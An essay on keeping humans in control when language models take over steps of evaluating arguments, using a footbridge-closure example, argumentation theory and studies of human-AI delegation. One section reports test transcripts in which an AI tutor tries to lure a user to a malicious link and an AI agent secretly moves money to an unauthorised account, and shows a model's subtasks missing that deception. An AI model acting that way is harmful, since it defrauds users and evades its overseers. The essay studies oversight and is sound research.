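# Keeping humans in control when machines do part of the work of evaluating arguments

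## The steps of evaluating an argument and what delegating them means

To evaluate an argument is to judge whether the reasons given for a conclusion are acceptable, relevant and strong enough to support it. The work divides into steps, such as listing the argument's premises, looking for evidence, raising objections and writing a reasoned verdict. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, like the one behind ChatGPT) can now do every step, often in under a minute. The evaluator, the person responsible for the verdict, can delegate any of them to such a system. This saves time and may improve the result, but the evaluator may end up signing a judgement based on reasons that were never their own.

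Suppose an engineer who has designed thirty bridges says that a footbridge is unsafe, so the council should close it. A councillor must judge this argument before the council votes.

### Taking the argument apart

The councillor starts by finding the conclusion and the premises, and sees that the engineer's short statement contains two arguments. In the first, the engineer's word supports the conclusion that the footbridge is unsafe, and in the second, that conclusion becomes a premise for closing it.

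The next step is to identify the premises that nobody stated. One is that a person who has designed thirty bridges can tell whether this one is safe. Another is that a council should close an unsafe bridge rather than prop it up or limit how many people cross at a time. Logicians call an argument with such gaps an enthymeme. Speakers leave out a premise because it seems obvious or, as *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) observes, because they would rather nobody examined it.

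The councillor can then identify the type of each argument. Argumentation theorists have catalogued the recurring patterns of everyday reasoning, which they call schemes, and each scheme has a set of critical questions for testing arguments of that type. The step from the engineer's word to "unsafe" is an argument from expert opinion. The step from "unsafe" to "close it" is practical reasoning, which concludes that someone ought to take an action because it would achieve a goal. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) illustrates the practical scheme with an argument for raising the minimum wage. The critical questions for this scheme are whether other goals conflict with this one, whether a different action would achieve it better, what consequences the action would have and whether it is feasible. For the footbridge, closure might send schoolchildren across a main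 road instead, and a temporary prop might cost less than a detour.

### Six questions for the engineer

The philosopher Douglas Walton developed the scheme for expert opinion over several decades. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) gives it two premises: a source E is an expert in a domain containing proposition A, and E asserts that A is true. The conclusion is that A is true. Here E is the engineer and A is "the footbridge is unsafe". The scheme comes with six critical questions.

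- Expertise: "How credible is E as an expert source?" Thirty bridges count for a good deal, though the councillor might ask how they have held up.
- Field: "Is E an expert in the field F that A is in?" Designing new road bridges is different work from assessing an old timber footbridge.
- Opinion: "What did E assert that implies A?" Perhaps the engineer only said that the bridge would fail today's design code, and a reporter turned this into "unsafe".
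- Trustworthiness: "Is E personally reliable as a source?" An engineer whose firm hopes to build the replacement has a motive to find fault.
- Consistency: "Is A consistent with what other experts assert?" The council's own inspector may have passed the bridge last spring.
- Backup evidence: "Is E's assertion based on evidence?" The engineer may have measured the decay in the beams, or may have walked across once.

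If the councillor asks any of these questions and gets no adequate answer, the argument defaults, meaning that accepting its premises no longer commits anyone to its conclusion. An adequate answer restores the argument until the councillor asks another question. Walton also lists sub-questions about bias, honesty and conscientiousness. He groups them under expertise, although they seem to bear at least as much on trustworthiness.

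According to Walton, some questions put an argument in doubt merely by being asked, while others do so only if the questioner brings some evidence. He treats the first kind as assumptions, which the person making the argument has to defend on request. Whether the engineer's claim has evidence behind it is one of these. The second kind are exceptions, which the doubter has to support. Whether the engineer is trustworthy is an exception, since anyone can insinuate that an engineer is untrustworthy, and the insinuation alone should not defeat the argument. The distinction matters more when an assistant can effortlessly produce dozens of doubts.

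The philosopher Moti Mizrahi holds that arguments from expert opinion are weak even when their premises are true, and cites studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi has reduced the scheme to "an expert says it, therefore it is so", and that the fuller version yields only a provisional conclusion, open to questioning throughout. The reply is logically fair, but it doesn't settle the empirical question of whether experts who pass the six questions are right more often than experts who fail, which must be true for the questions to help.

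### Evidence, support and verdict

To check the evidence, the councillor has to look outside the argument by reading the inspection report, finding the load calculation, and confirming that the thirty bridges exist. The councillor then judges how well the premises support the conclusion, given what the checks found.

Carneades, a program that Thomas Gordon and Walton developed, shows what judging the support involves. The user enters which statements to accept or reject, and the program computes which conclusions follow under a chosen standard of proof. Let *p* be the weight of the strongest applicable argument for a claim and *c* the weight of the strongest one against it. The weakest standard, a scintilla of evidence, requires only one applicable argument for the claim. Preponderance of the evidence requires *p* > *c*. Clear and convincing evidence also requires *p* to exceed a threshold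 α and *p* − *c* to exceed a threshold β. Proof beyond reasonable doubt further requires *c* to be below a threshold γ, which the user has to supply. If *p* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.4, with α at 0.5, β at 0.2 and γ at 0.3, the claim that the bridge is unsafe meets the clear and convincing standard but not the one beyond reasonable doubt. A council cannot learn from an inspection report which of these two standards to apply.

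Counterarguments come in two forms, which Walton takes from the philosopher John Pollock. A rebutter denies the claim, for example by citing a load test last month that found the footbridge sound. An undercutter shows that the reason given doesn't support the claim, for example because the engineer was looking at drawings of a different bridge. The footbridge may still be unsafe, but the engineer's word is no longer a reason to think so. The councillor weighs the counterarguments that survive, including those against closure itself, and gives the verdict.

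Several of these steps involve value judgements. Every bridge has some chance of failing, so calling one "unsafe" means that the chance is higher than people should have to bear. An engineer can estimate the chance, but the council has to decide how much risk is tolerable on a path that children use, and how to weigh a small risk of collapse against a certain and daily detour. Finding the premises or looking up a report involves much less value judgement, though someone still has to decide how much checking is enough.

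### Grading automation

Designers of cockpits and control rooms were deciding what to hand to machines long before language models existed. Many of them use the model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, on a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At successive levels near the middle, it suggests one option, carries that option out if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At the highest level, it acts by itself and ignores the human.

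The steps of an evaluation fit into these stages roughly as follows.

| Step | Stage | Value judgement | Systems that do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the conclusion and premises | Acquiring information | Little | Argument mining |
| Supply unstated premises | Analysing | Some: what a council owes its residents | Argument mining, chatbots |
| Identify the type of argument | Analysing | Little | Scheme classifiers |
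| Ask the critical questions | Analysing | Some: which doubts deserve an answer | Question generation |
| Check the evidence | Acquiring information | Little: how much checking is enough | Search and fact-checking |
| Judge the support | Analysing | Yes: the standard of proof | Quality raters, Carneades |
| Weigh counterarguments | Selecting a decision | Yes: collapse against detour | Counterargument generators, chatbots |
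| Give the verdict | Selecting a decision | Yes: how much risk is tolerable | Chatbots that draft verdicts |

Carrying out the decision would mean issuing the closure order and putting barriers across the path, which lie outside the evaluation. The fit is imperfect, because an evaluator goes back to acquiring information whenever a critical question requires it, and choosing a standard of proof is arguably already part of selecting a decision.

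The scale is still useful because it can show that a councillor delegates some tasks more than others, which asking whether the councillor "uses AI" would miss. A councillor might let an assistant fetch every inspection record unsupervised but accept no suggestions about the vote. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A councillor who receives a one-page summary of a forty-page report now has the job of checking summaries instead of reading reports.

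### Machines that do the steps

Argument mining is the use of software to find arguments in text and work out their structure. Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that does this through a series of separate requests to a language model. It lists the statements that belong to the argument, identifies the main conclusion, and works backwards to the premises for and against it, then to the premises of those premises. It uses further requests to add unstated premises to each link and to distinguish undercutters from rebutters. The output is a diagram that a person can inspect.

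On 42 short arguments from a textbook, the system found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time and the right links between statements about 81% of the time. Two raters gave the unstated premises it supplied an average of 2.86 out of 3. It could not handle arguments whose conclusion was itself unstated. It did badly on longer student essays, scoring 33 out of 100 for marking the right passages, against 85 for an earlier system trained for the purpose. Part of that gap comes from a scoring rule that requires an exact match of wording, so the figure overstates how badly the system did. The structure it found also varied considerably from one run to the next, which is a bigger problem for an evaluator. The models were GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken.

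Researchers have also turned much of the rest of the work into machine tasks. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) assembled 46 such tasks from 33 datasets. They include extracting premises, generating the unstated link between a premise and a conclusion, sorting arguments into schemes, spotting fallacies, rating an argument's quality as low, medium or high, and writing a counterargument. They don't include asking critical questions about an argument or checking a claim against outside sources. The models they tested had plenty of room for improvement. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT models were better than Llama and DeepSeek at labelling statements as supporting or attacking one another.

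Fact-checking systems search for evidence and compare a claim with it. Calvo Figueras and Agerri note that language models are handicapped in this work because their knowledge goes out of date and they sometimes make things up. They propose that models generate critical questions instead, which requires no outside knowledge and which models could already do passably in 2024.

General chatbots do several steps at once. Buckingham Shum (2024), in *Generative AI for Critical Analysis*, gave GPT-4 an argument built much like the one about the footbridge: the world must cut global warming because the UN's climate panel recommends it. The model correctly classed it as an argument from authority and spelled out the premises it relied on. A chatbot built on GPT-4 did less well with a long open letter about AI. Its map of the letter's reasoning looked professional but included argument types that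 do not exist, such as "argument from precaution", and a summary of a point the letter never made. Someone who knew the schemes could see these errors at once, but a busy councillor would probably miss them.

People and machines can also share a step. HyEnA, which van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues (2024) present in *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining*, extracts the main arguments from thousands of public comments. The test material came from some 26,000 Dutch citizens who had commented in 2020 on relaxing Covid restrictions. Experts working by hand had managed to process less than 8% of it. HyEnA splits the work into three phases:

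1. An algorithm picks comments that differ as much as possible from those a reader has already seen, and the reader writes down any new argument in his or her own words.
2. The software ranks pairs of these arguments by similarity and asks people about selected pairs only. From their answers it infers the rest, which saves about 60% of the comparisons, and it groups arguments that make the same point.
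3. A language model writes one sentence to represent each group.

Raters judged 80% of HyEnA's matches between comments and arguments correct, against 56% for a fully automatic method. On a varied set of comments that both methods had processed, HyEnA matched 34% to at least one argument and the automatic method matched 16%. HyEnA's readers recovered 25 of the experts' 30 arguments and found 10 that the experts had missed. They read 765 comments, while the experts had read an estimated 3,000. The automatic method predates today's language models, however, and a current model might do much better. The sentences that the machine contributed in HyEnA's last phase also made matches slightly less accurate.

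Van der Meer and colleagues used software for routine tasks and people for the tasks where software makes serious errors. Another reason they had people read the comments was that reading strangers' opinions helps citizens understand one another. Several readers reported more sympathy for views they had read in the comments.

Another way to divide the work is for the machine to draft and the human to correct. *A Hybrid Human-AI Approach for Argument Map Creation From Transcripts* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2024) proposes that a language model turn a meeting transcript into an argument map. A curator then approves, edits or rejects each entry, and the software logs every change. In a trial on a European Parliament session, one model left out all the counterarguments. A curator who reviews a draft entry by entry can remove its errors, but there is no entry to review for an objection the draft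 omits.

### Delegating a step and delegating the verdict

*Delegation* here means letting the assistant do a step and using its result. If the councillor reads the assistant's list of premises and throws it away, that step has not been delegated. Recent work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, emphasizes authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as a transfer of the authority to execute a task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

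Tomašev and colleagues also list features of a task that affect how safely one can delegate it, and the steps of an evaluation differ widely in these features. The councillor can easily check whether the inspection report gives a figure for decay in the beams. Deciding how much risk is tolerable is subjective, and for such tasks they want a human to specify the values. Reversibility also matters, because the council can reopen a footbridge it closed by mistake but cannot undo a collapse.

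Suppose the councillor asks an assistant to list the premises and find the inspection report, reads both, puts the six questions to the engineer and decides. That councillor has delegated two steps. A colleague who asks the assistant whether the council should close the footbridge, reads "yes" and votes yes has delegated the verdict, although the minutes will record both votes in the same way. Many real cases lie between these two. A third councillor might delegate each of the first seven steps separately, read a summary of the results and then sincerely make a personal decision, but base it only on what the assistant included.

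These cases look the same in the voting record, so we need two other questions to tell them apart. The first is when evaluators have lost control. They are fully in control if they set the question and the standards, can change any step, and reach the verdict for reasons they understand. They have lost control once the verdict no longer depends on their own reasons, even if they formally give it. The second question is when responsibility has moved, where being responsible can mean having caused the verdict, having to answer for it, or feeling answerable for it. The two answers can differ. For example, the colleague who voted "yes" on the assistant's word had lost control of the verdict, but residents who want to know why their footbridge is shut will still write to that colleague.

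## How a choice made in one step changes the final verdict

Before the councillor votes, an assistant makes choices in work that mostly looks clerical. Some of these choices can reverse the verdict without any sign of them in the result.

### Choices inside five ordinary steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the councillor no longer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | A forty-page inspection report | One page | Which findings the assistant left out |
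| Supplying unstated premises | The engineer's two claims | The claims and a premise linking them | How strong a premise would have been fair |
| Labelling the argument type | The engineer's statement | "Expert opinion" | Which other labels, and so which questions, would have fitted |
| Selecting evidence | Everything a search returned | A few quotations | The text around each quotation |
| Setting thresholds | Scores for strength or credibility | "Accept" or "reject" | Where the cut-off lies |

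A summary can mislead without containing an error. "The inspector found significant decay in the timber" may be accurate even if all the decay is in the handrail. *Does the human still make the decision?*, a blog post by benjosaur, gives an example from government software projects, which must not delegate decisions to AI. Suppose software labels the themes in thousands of responses to a public consultation, and officials then decide what to do. The themes shape the officials' understanding of what the public wants, and therefore which policies they consider. benjosaur concedes that officials who did the labelling by hand would also disagree with one another, so a different outcome doesn't by itself prove that anyone has lost control.

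The choice of model can matter as much as the instructions. In their European Parliament trial, Anastasiou and De Liddo gave three models the same session with Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank. In the extracts they published, GPT-3.5's map has two main positions, both about inflation. GPT-4's has one on inflation and one on the euro's first 25 years. Gemini Advanced's has one on the euro's success and one on the bank's commitment to continuing it. Someone who read only the Gemini extract might not realise that inflation was a worry.

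Supplying a premise means deciding how much to attribute to the speaker. For the footbridge, an assistant might supply "a council must close any unsafe bridge". The conclusion then follows, but the premise is easy to reject because a temporary prop might be enough. The assistant might instead supply "a council should consider closing an unsafe bridge". Few people would reject that, but it only supports considering closure. The engineer stated neither premise. *GroundWork* (2026) notes that users still need to inspect and correct what a language model reconstructs, but the councillor can do so only if the assistant has marked the premise as its own addition.

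The label matters because it determines the critical questions. If the assistant treats the whole statement as practical reasoning, the councillor will ask about detours and costs, and may never ask whether the engineer is trustworthy. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) had a model turn 112 short texts into argument graphs, which are diagrams of statements and the links between them. In 24 of the graphs, the model used labels that are not argument types, such as "undercutter_argument", which names a way of attacking an argument. Neither the software that checked the graphs nor a second language model acting as reviewer could catch these labels, because neither had a list of the permitted ones.

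A quotation taken out of context can support a false conclusion. In an experiment by the research non-profit Ought (2020), judges assessed claims about film reviews from quotations alone. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and the full review mentioned that one was a college graduate. Ought describes such quotations as making a claim seem more than 60% likely when read alone, though someone who has read the whole text would consider it less than 10% likely. The facts that countered the quotation were often spread over several paragraphs, so the opposing side had no short passage to quote in reply.

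Ought also showed how much the verdict depends on a threshold. Several judges estimated how likely each step of an argument was to hold. To combine their estimates, the researchers had to choose which percentile to use and how high it had to be for the step to pass. They tried three settings on the same judgements.

| Estimate used | Must exceed | True claims that passed | Passed claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
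|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the lowest) | 29% | 38% | 90% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 25% | 60% | 55% |

A councillor who receives only "pass" or "fail" can't tell which of these settings produced it.

### A missing argument

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung invented a way to calculate which arguments survive a dispute, and it shows how an omission can reverse the result. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. The calculation does not use the content of the arguments.

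Take three arguments about the footbridge:

- A: The engineer says that the footbridge is unsafe, so it is unsafe.
- B: A rival contractor pays the engineer, so the engineer's word is no reason to believe this.
- C: That payment ended five years ago.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set S if S contains a reply to every attack on it, meaning that for each attacker, some argument in S attacks that attacker. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. The *grounded extension* is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. With finitely many arguments, one can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes:

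1. F(∅) = {C}, because nothing attacks C, while A and B each have an attacker that the empty set cannot answer.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}, because C answers the only attack on A.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the calculation stops.

The grounded extension is {A, C}, and the engineer's argument stands. Now suppose the step that extracts arguments from the documents misses C. Nothing attacks B any more, so F(∅) = {B}. Nothing defends A against B, so F({B}) = {B}, and the calculation stops with the engineer's argument rejected. The footbridge stays open if no other argument favours closing it.

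The calculation is correct both times, so a councillor who reruns it, or asks a mathematician to check it, will find no error. The fault lies in how the arguments and attacks were extracted. Pirozelli and colleagues point out that work on these frameworks typically assumes that the arguments and attacks are already there.

An omission can also leave a dispute without a winner. Dung begins with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that their governments cannot negotiate because the second's government doesn't recognise the first's. The second replies that neither government recognises the other. The first then says that the second's government is a terrorist one, which justifies refusing to recognise it. When all three remarks are included, the grounded extension contains both of the first speaker's arguments. If the last remark is left out, the two remaining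 arguments attack each other and the grounded extension is empty.

People's judgments don't quite match the calculation. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010), participants accepted an argument again once a reply had defeated its attacker, but with less confidence than if nobody had attacked it. A councillor who had read all three arguments might therefore trust the engineer a little less than before, while the grounded extension fully restores A. Choosing this method is another decision that the evaluator may never see.

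### When every argument is present

The result can still change if the software finds all three arguments but links them wrongly. If it labels C as supporting B, the engineer's argument fails again. These labels vary a good deal with the method. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares two ways of getting them from a language model. One asks the model for the label, and the other also uses the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. On the same debates, the first method labelled 33% of relations as attacks and the second labelled 46%. The first method also labelled speakers as attacking their own arguments more than twice as often as the second did.

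Some systems use scores to decide the direction of an attack. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) presents one for checking facts. When two pieces of evidence contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one, and a tie produces no attack. If a model gave B a credibility of 0.71 and C a credibility of 0.70, B would attack C. The grounded extension would then be {B}, and the engineer's argument would be rejected because of a difference of 0.01.

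Han and colleagues also tested systems that predict the outcome of debates. In these, a language model builds a tree of arguments, and a formula turns their strengths into a verdict. An existing system of this kind got about 65% of cases right, while a language model that answered directly got 74%. The researchers then built the arguments around what the actual speakers had said, and changed how a model scored them and where the calculation started. Accuracy rose to 78%. The formula stayed essentially the same, so it can account for little of the gain, but it's hard to say how much each of the other changes contributed because they were made together.

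### Checking for what is missing

Bąba and Chudziak observe that developers use programs like the one that computes the grounded extension to reach verdicts, but could also use them to check the graph. They propose flagging any graph whose main claim is defeated. This would flag the footbridge graph without C, and someone might then go back to the documents. It would not flag a graph missing B, because the engineer's argument would look sound.

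They also tested a language model as a reviewer by inserting faults into correct graphs, such as duplicate identifiers and circular support. The model found nearly all of them, but it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and on about 6% it gave different verdicts when shown the same graph again. An ordinary program found every fault in about a millisecond. However, none of the faults was a missing argument. The program checks that every statement in the graph occurs in the source text. Detecting that C is missing would require checking that every argument in the source occurs in the graph, and someone or something would have to understand the source to do that.

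Researchers have extended Dung's theory to arguments that may or may not exist. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) calls an argument *stable* if its status stays the same however the uncertain arguments and attacks turn out. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) applies this to a police officer with a report that someone has scammed a buyer, Tom. Nothing attacks the argument that Tom was scammed at first, but it may fall if the delivery simply went wrong, so the officer should find out about the delivery before giving advice.

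In the footbridge example, suppose the software lists C as uncertain. The engineer's argument stands if the payment has ended and falls if it hasn't, so its status is not stable, and the councillor knows to ask whether the payment has ended. Working out which uncertain items matter can take a lot of computation, and *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) identifies a version of the problem that is easier to solve. But the method only helps if somebody has thought of C. If the extraction step missed it, the software would report that the rejection of A is stable.

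### How errors accumulate

If five steps are independent and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten steps it falls to about 60%. For all five to be right together 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

When one model does every step, its errors are often not independent. A model that misses the irony in a sentence while listing premises will probably miss it again while checking evidence, so its errors tend to fall on the same arguments. If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time, all five would be right 95% of the time if their errors always coincided, and 75% if they never did. Clustered errors therefore raise the share of faultless evaluations, but they are harder to find because a second pass by the same model is likely to repeat them.

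The steps also aren't independent when each uses the result of the one before. An assistant might judge support correctly 95% of the time when the premises are right, but far less often when they are wrong. The 77% still holds if each 95% describes performance on correct input, because an evaluation with a wrong premise already counts as a failure. But the evaluator can't rely on later steps to correct earlier mistakes.

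An evaluation can also reach the correct verdict despite mistakes. If an assistant misses both the payment and the fact that it ended, the two omissions cancel out: nothing opposes A, so A stands, as it does in the full analysis. A councillor who tested the assistant only by its verdicts would count this as a success.

### Factored cognition

Some AI safety researchers deliberately divide hard intellectual tasks into pieces so small that a person can do one without seeing the others, an approach called *factored cognition*. If this worked, people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do by checking its work one piece at a time.

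Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought posted an introduction to the idea in December 2018, according to a list of posts on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the LessWrong forum. That same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a related scheme called iterated distillation and amplification. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a scheme in which people answer the subtasks and an AI system learns to reproduce and extend their reasoning. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had early success using a similar method to summarise whole books.

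Ought's film-review experiment tested whether the idea works for evaluating arguments. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations. A second expert added quotations against them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and one weak step was enough to reject the whole claim.

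Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, and with thresholds chosen afterwards to suit the data, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly and accepted only one of the 25 false ones. With more ordinary thresholds, it accepted nine false claims. In eight of those cases, judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. The second expert could do little to show them the omission, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and a review doesn't list what it leaves out.

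### Splitting and recombining by machine

In Ought's experiment, people divided up the argument and a fixed rule combined the results. Xu and colleagues tested a design in which a language model did both. This test was part of a larger study of complementarity, which means that people and AI together do better than either alone. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already found some complementarity in fact-checking, and the new study tested whether it extends to other tasks.

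The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The deception questions asked whether the AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. More than 420 lay people recruited online also answered questions. They could search the web but didn't see the model's answers. The researchers dropped one set of questions on which GPT-5-mini scored 98%, and used 40% of the rest to tune their methods.

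On the remaining 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of the human participants was right 49.9% of the time. The best rules for using confidence to choose between the two answers reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, which is too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. A perfect rule would have reached 77.8%, because the model was wrong and the people right on only 85 questions (8.9%). The actual rule sent only nine of those 85 to people, because the model was fairly confident of its wrong answers to the others. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The choice of cut-off therefore ruled out in advance most of the human answers that would have corrected the model.

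The researchers also tried two kinds of assistance on the questions where the model was least confident, keeping 122 of them for testing. In one, participants saw the model's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the model got right, where participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. So participants were mainly adopting the model's correct answers and seldom correcting its mistakes.

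The other kind of assistance was delegating subtasks. GPT-5-mini split each question into almost nine subtasks on average, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. A person had to answer any subtask where its confidence was below 0.8 and could override its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one. The accuracy figures below are for majority answers, and the last column includes questions from pilot rounds.

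| Questions | Number | People alone | AI alone | Delegation | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for facts | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% | 49% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% | 33% |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% | 23% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% | 21% |
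| Deception (three sets) | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Delegation scored 10 points higher than people alone on searching for facts, 25 points higher on long stories and 18 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. The tests had so few questions that these gains amount to two, four and two extra correct answers. The fact-finding questions suited the method because they break into separate look-ups, such as finding the year of one event and then who took office in that year. On the long stories, people answered only about one subtask in 200 and the result exactly matched the model's score when working alone, so most of that gain came from replacing people with the model.

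Xu and colleagues summarise the result on deception as no gain from delegation, but their detailed figures show a loss. People alone got nine of the 17 questions right, and delegation got none right. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this case into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The model answered all 14 confidently and sent none to a person. Neither list included checking whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

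A similar gap appeared in some of the logic puzzles. The model translated each character's statement into formal logic as a subtask, but it didn't create a subtask for working out which statements could be true together. It did that when it recombined the answers. On some of the science questions, it answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence and still reached the wrong final answer, and no person took part.

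### What is left to the person who fills in parts

Participants could change the answer to any subtask on the list, but they could not add a missing subtask or decide how the answers were combined. A councillor in the same position might carefully answer "how deep is the decay?" and "when was the last inspection?" But if the list has no question about who pays the engineer, those answers can't bring B or C into the evaluation. The councillor may not notice the gap, because each question on the list is sensible.

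This is control over some of the inputs, which falls well short of full control over the verdict, or being *in the lead*. A person's work on the subtasks can still be useful, as the fact-finding questions suggest, and may even improve the verdict. But the effort they put into it is poor evidence that they control the verdict.

Splitting a task doesn't have to take so much control away from people. In Ought's experiment, people wrote the smaller claims, and the rule for combining the judgements was simple enough to state in a sentence. Under the strictest setting, a single sceptical judge could often stop a claim from passing. GPT-5-mini had no such rule to follow, so it could give a person's answer any weight.

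Xu and colleagues suggest several repairs. The model could first identify the kind of task, so that a question about deception always produces subtasks about the assistant's behaviour. The list could be limited to five or six subtasks and always include the one that settles the answer. People could also read the whole transcript with suspicious passages highlighted, so that they could notice things no subtask mentions. The researchers tested only one small model and one way of splitting questions, with no expert participants, so improved versions may well do better. A stronger model would probably write better lists, but people would have no more say over the verdict unless the design also let them change the list.

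## Tests of whether the human is in control

The minutes don't show whether a councillor was in control of the verdict, so a test of control has to look beyond the vote. Researchers have proposed several tests, but they designed them for weapons, self-driving cars and automated decisions about people rather than for arguments. The tests give opposite results on some versions of the footbridge case.

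### Treating the human as an oracle

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program cannot work out for itself. When the program reaches a step marked for a question, it writes the question down, gets the answer instantly and carries on. How the oracle finds the answer doesn't matter. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the same idea in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* to describe people who work with automated systems, treating the software as the program and the person as the oracle.

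They assume only that the developer can't predict the person's answer, since otherwise the developer could have written it into the software. They don't assume that the person is right or would give the same answer twice. Their test therefore examines the software, in particular whether the person's answers can change its output.

A question is a *real query* if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. Suppose the output is the verdict on the footbridge, and the assistant asks whether the rival contractor still pays the engineer. If the assistant will reject the engineer's argument after "yes" and accept it after "no", the query is real. If it asks whether to read the inspection report or the load calculation first, but then reads both and reaches the same verdict either way, the query isn't real. Stopping the software without a result doesn't count as an output,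 so a choice between "continue" and "stop" is never a real query.

The number of real queries separates three set-ups, and a developer could build the councillor's assistant in any of them.

In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The councillor pastes in the engineer's statement, and the assistant returns a finished verdict that the argument justifies closing the footbridge. The councillor can accept or reject this verdict, but can't get a different one.

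An *endpoint action* has exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. For example, the assistant drafts three verdicts (close the footbridge today, keep it open with a temporary prop, or keep it open until someone measures the beams), and the councillor picks one.

An *involved interaction* has more than one real query, and the number need not be limited in advance. The councillor types that an engineer has called the footbridge unsafe, and the assistant asks whether the engineer measured the decay. If the engineer didn't, the assistant asks whether the council could pay for a survey. If the engineer did, it asks what chance of collapse the council would tolerate on a path that children use, looks up the load calculation and asks another question. Each answer determines the next question, so the assistant could not have put all its questions on a form at the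 start.

In computability theory, an endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction and an involved interaction to a Turing reduction. With the same oracle, a program that can query it repeatedly can solve more problems than one that can query it only once. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that involved interactions have the greatest potential for safety and human agency. The mathematics supports only part of this conclusion, because being able to solve more problems doesn't guarantee that any particular assistant leaves the councillor in control.

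### Where counting queries misleads

The line between a veto and a choice is less clear than the definitions suggest. If the councillor discards the verdict "close the footbridge" and nothing else happens, the footbridge stays open. By the definition this is a stop without an output, but people who use the footbridge would call it a decision. If the developer adds a second button labelled "keep it open" that has the same effect as discarding the verdict, trivial monitoring becomes an endpoint action.

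Chiodo and colleagues themselves point out further problems. Software could ask "What is 1+1?" and act on the answer, although it could have done the sum alone. It could also ask how much risk the councillor will tolerate and then do the opposite. The query would be real, because the verdict would depend on the councillor's answer, but the councillor would hardly be in control. Software that ignores the answers asks no real queries, but from outside it looks just like software that uses them. To tell the two apart, someone would have to analyse everything the software might do.

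Questionnaires cause a different difficulty. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. A councillor could answer the questions in one short sitting but could never read a million draft verdicts. In computational terms, though, answering them one by one is almost the same as picking from a list of about a million finished verdicts, so a fixed questionnaire offers little more than an endpoint action.

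People can also undo a good set-up by the way they use it. A councillor who votes for closure whenever the assistant's risk score exceeds 50 has become predictable enough to be replaced by one line of code. Chiodo and colleagues see this slide back to trivial monitoring in a European court case about lenders who relied on scores from the credit agency SCHUFA. They think an involved interaction would have prevented it, because the lenders would have had to answer questions that need more than a yes or no. That seems optimistic now that a chatbot can suggest answers to its own questions.

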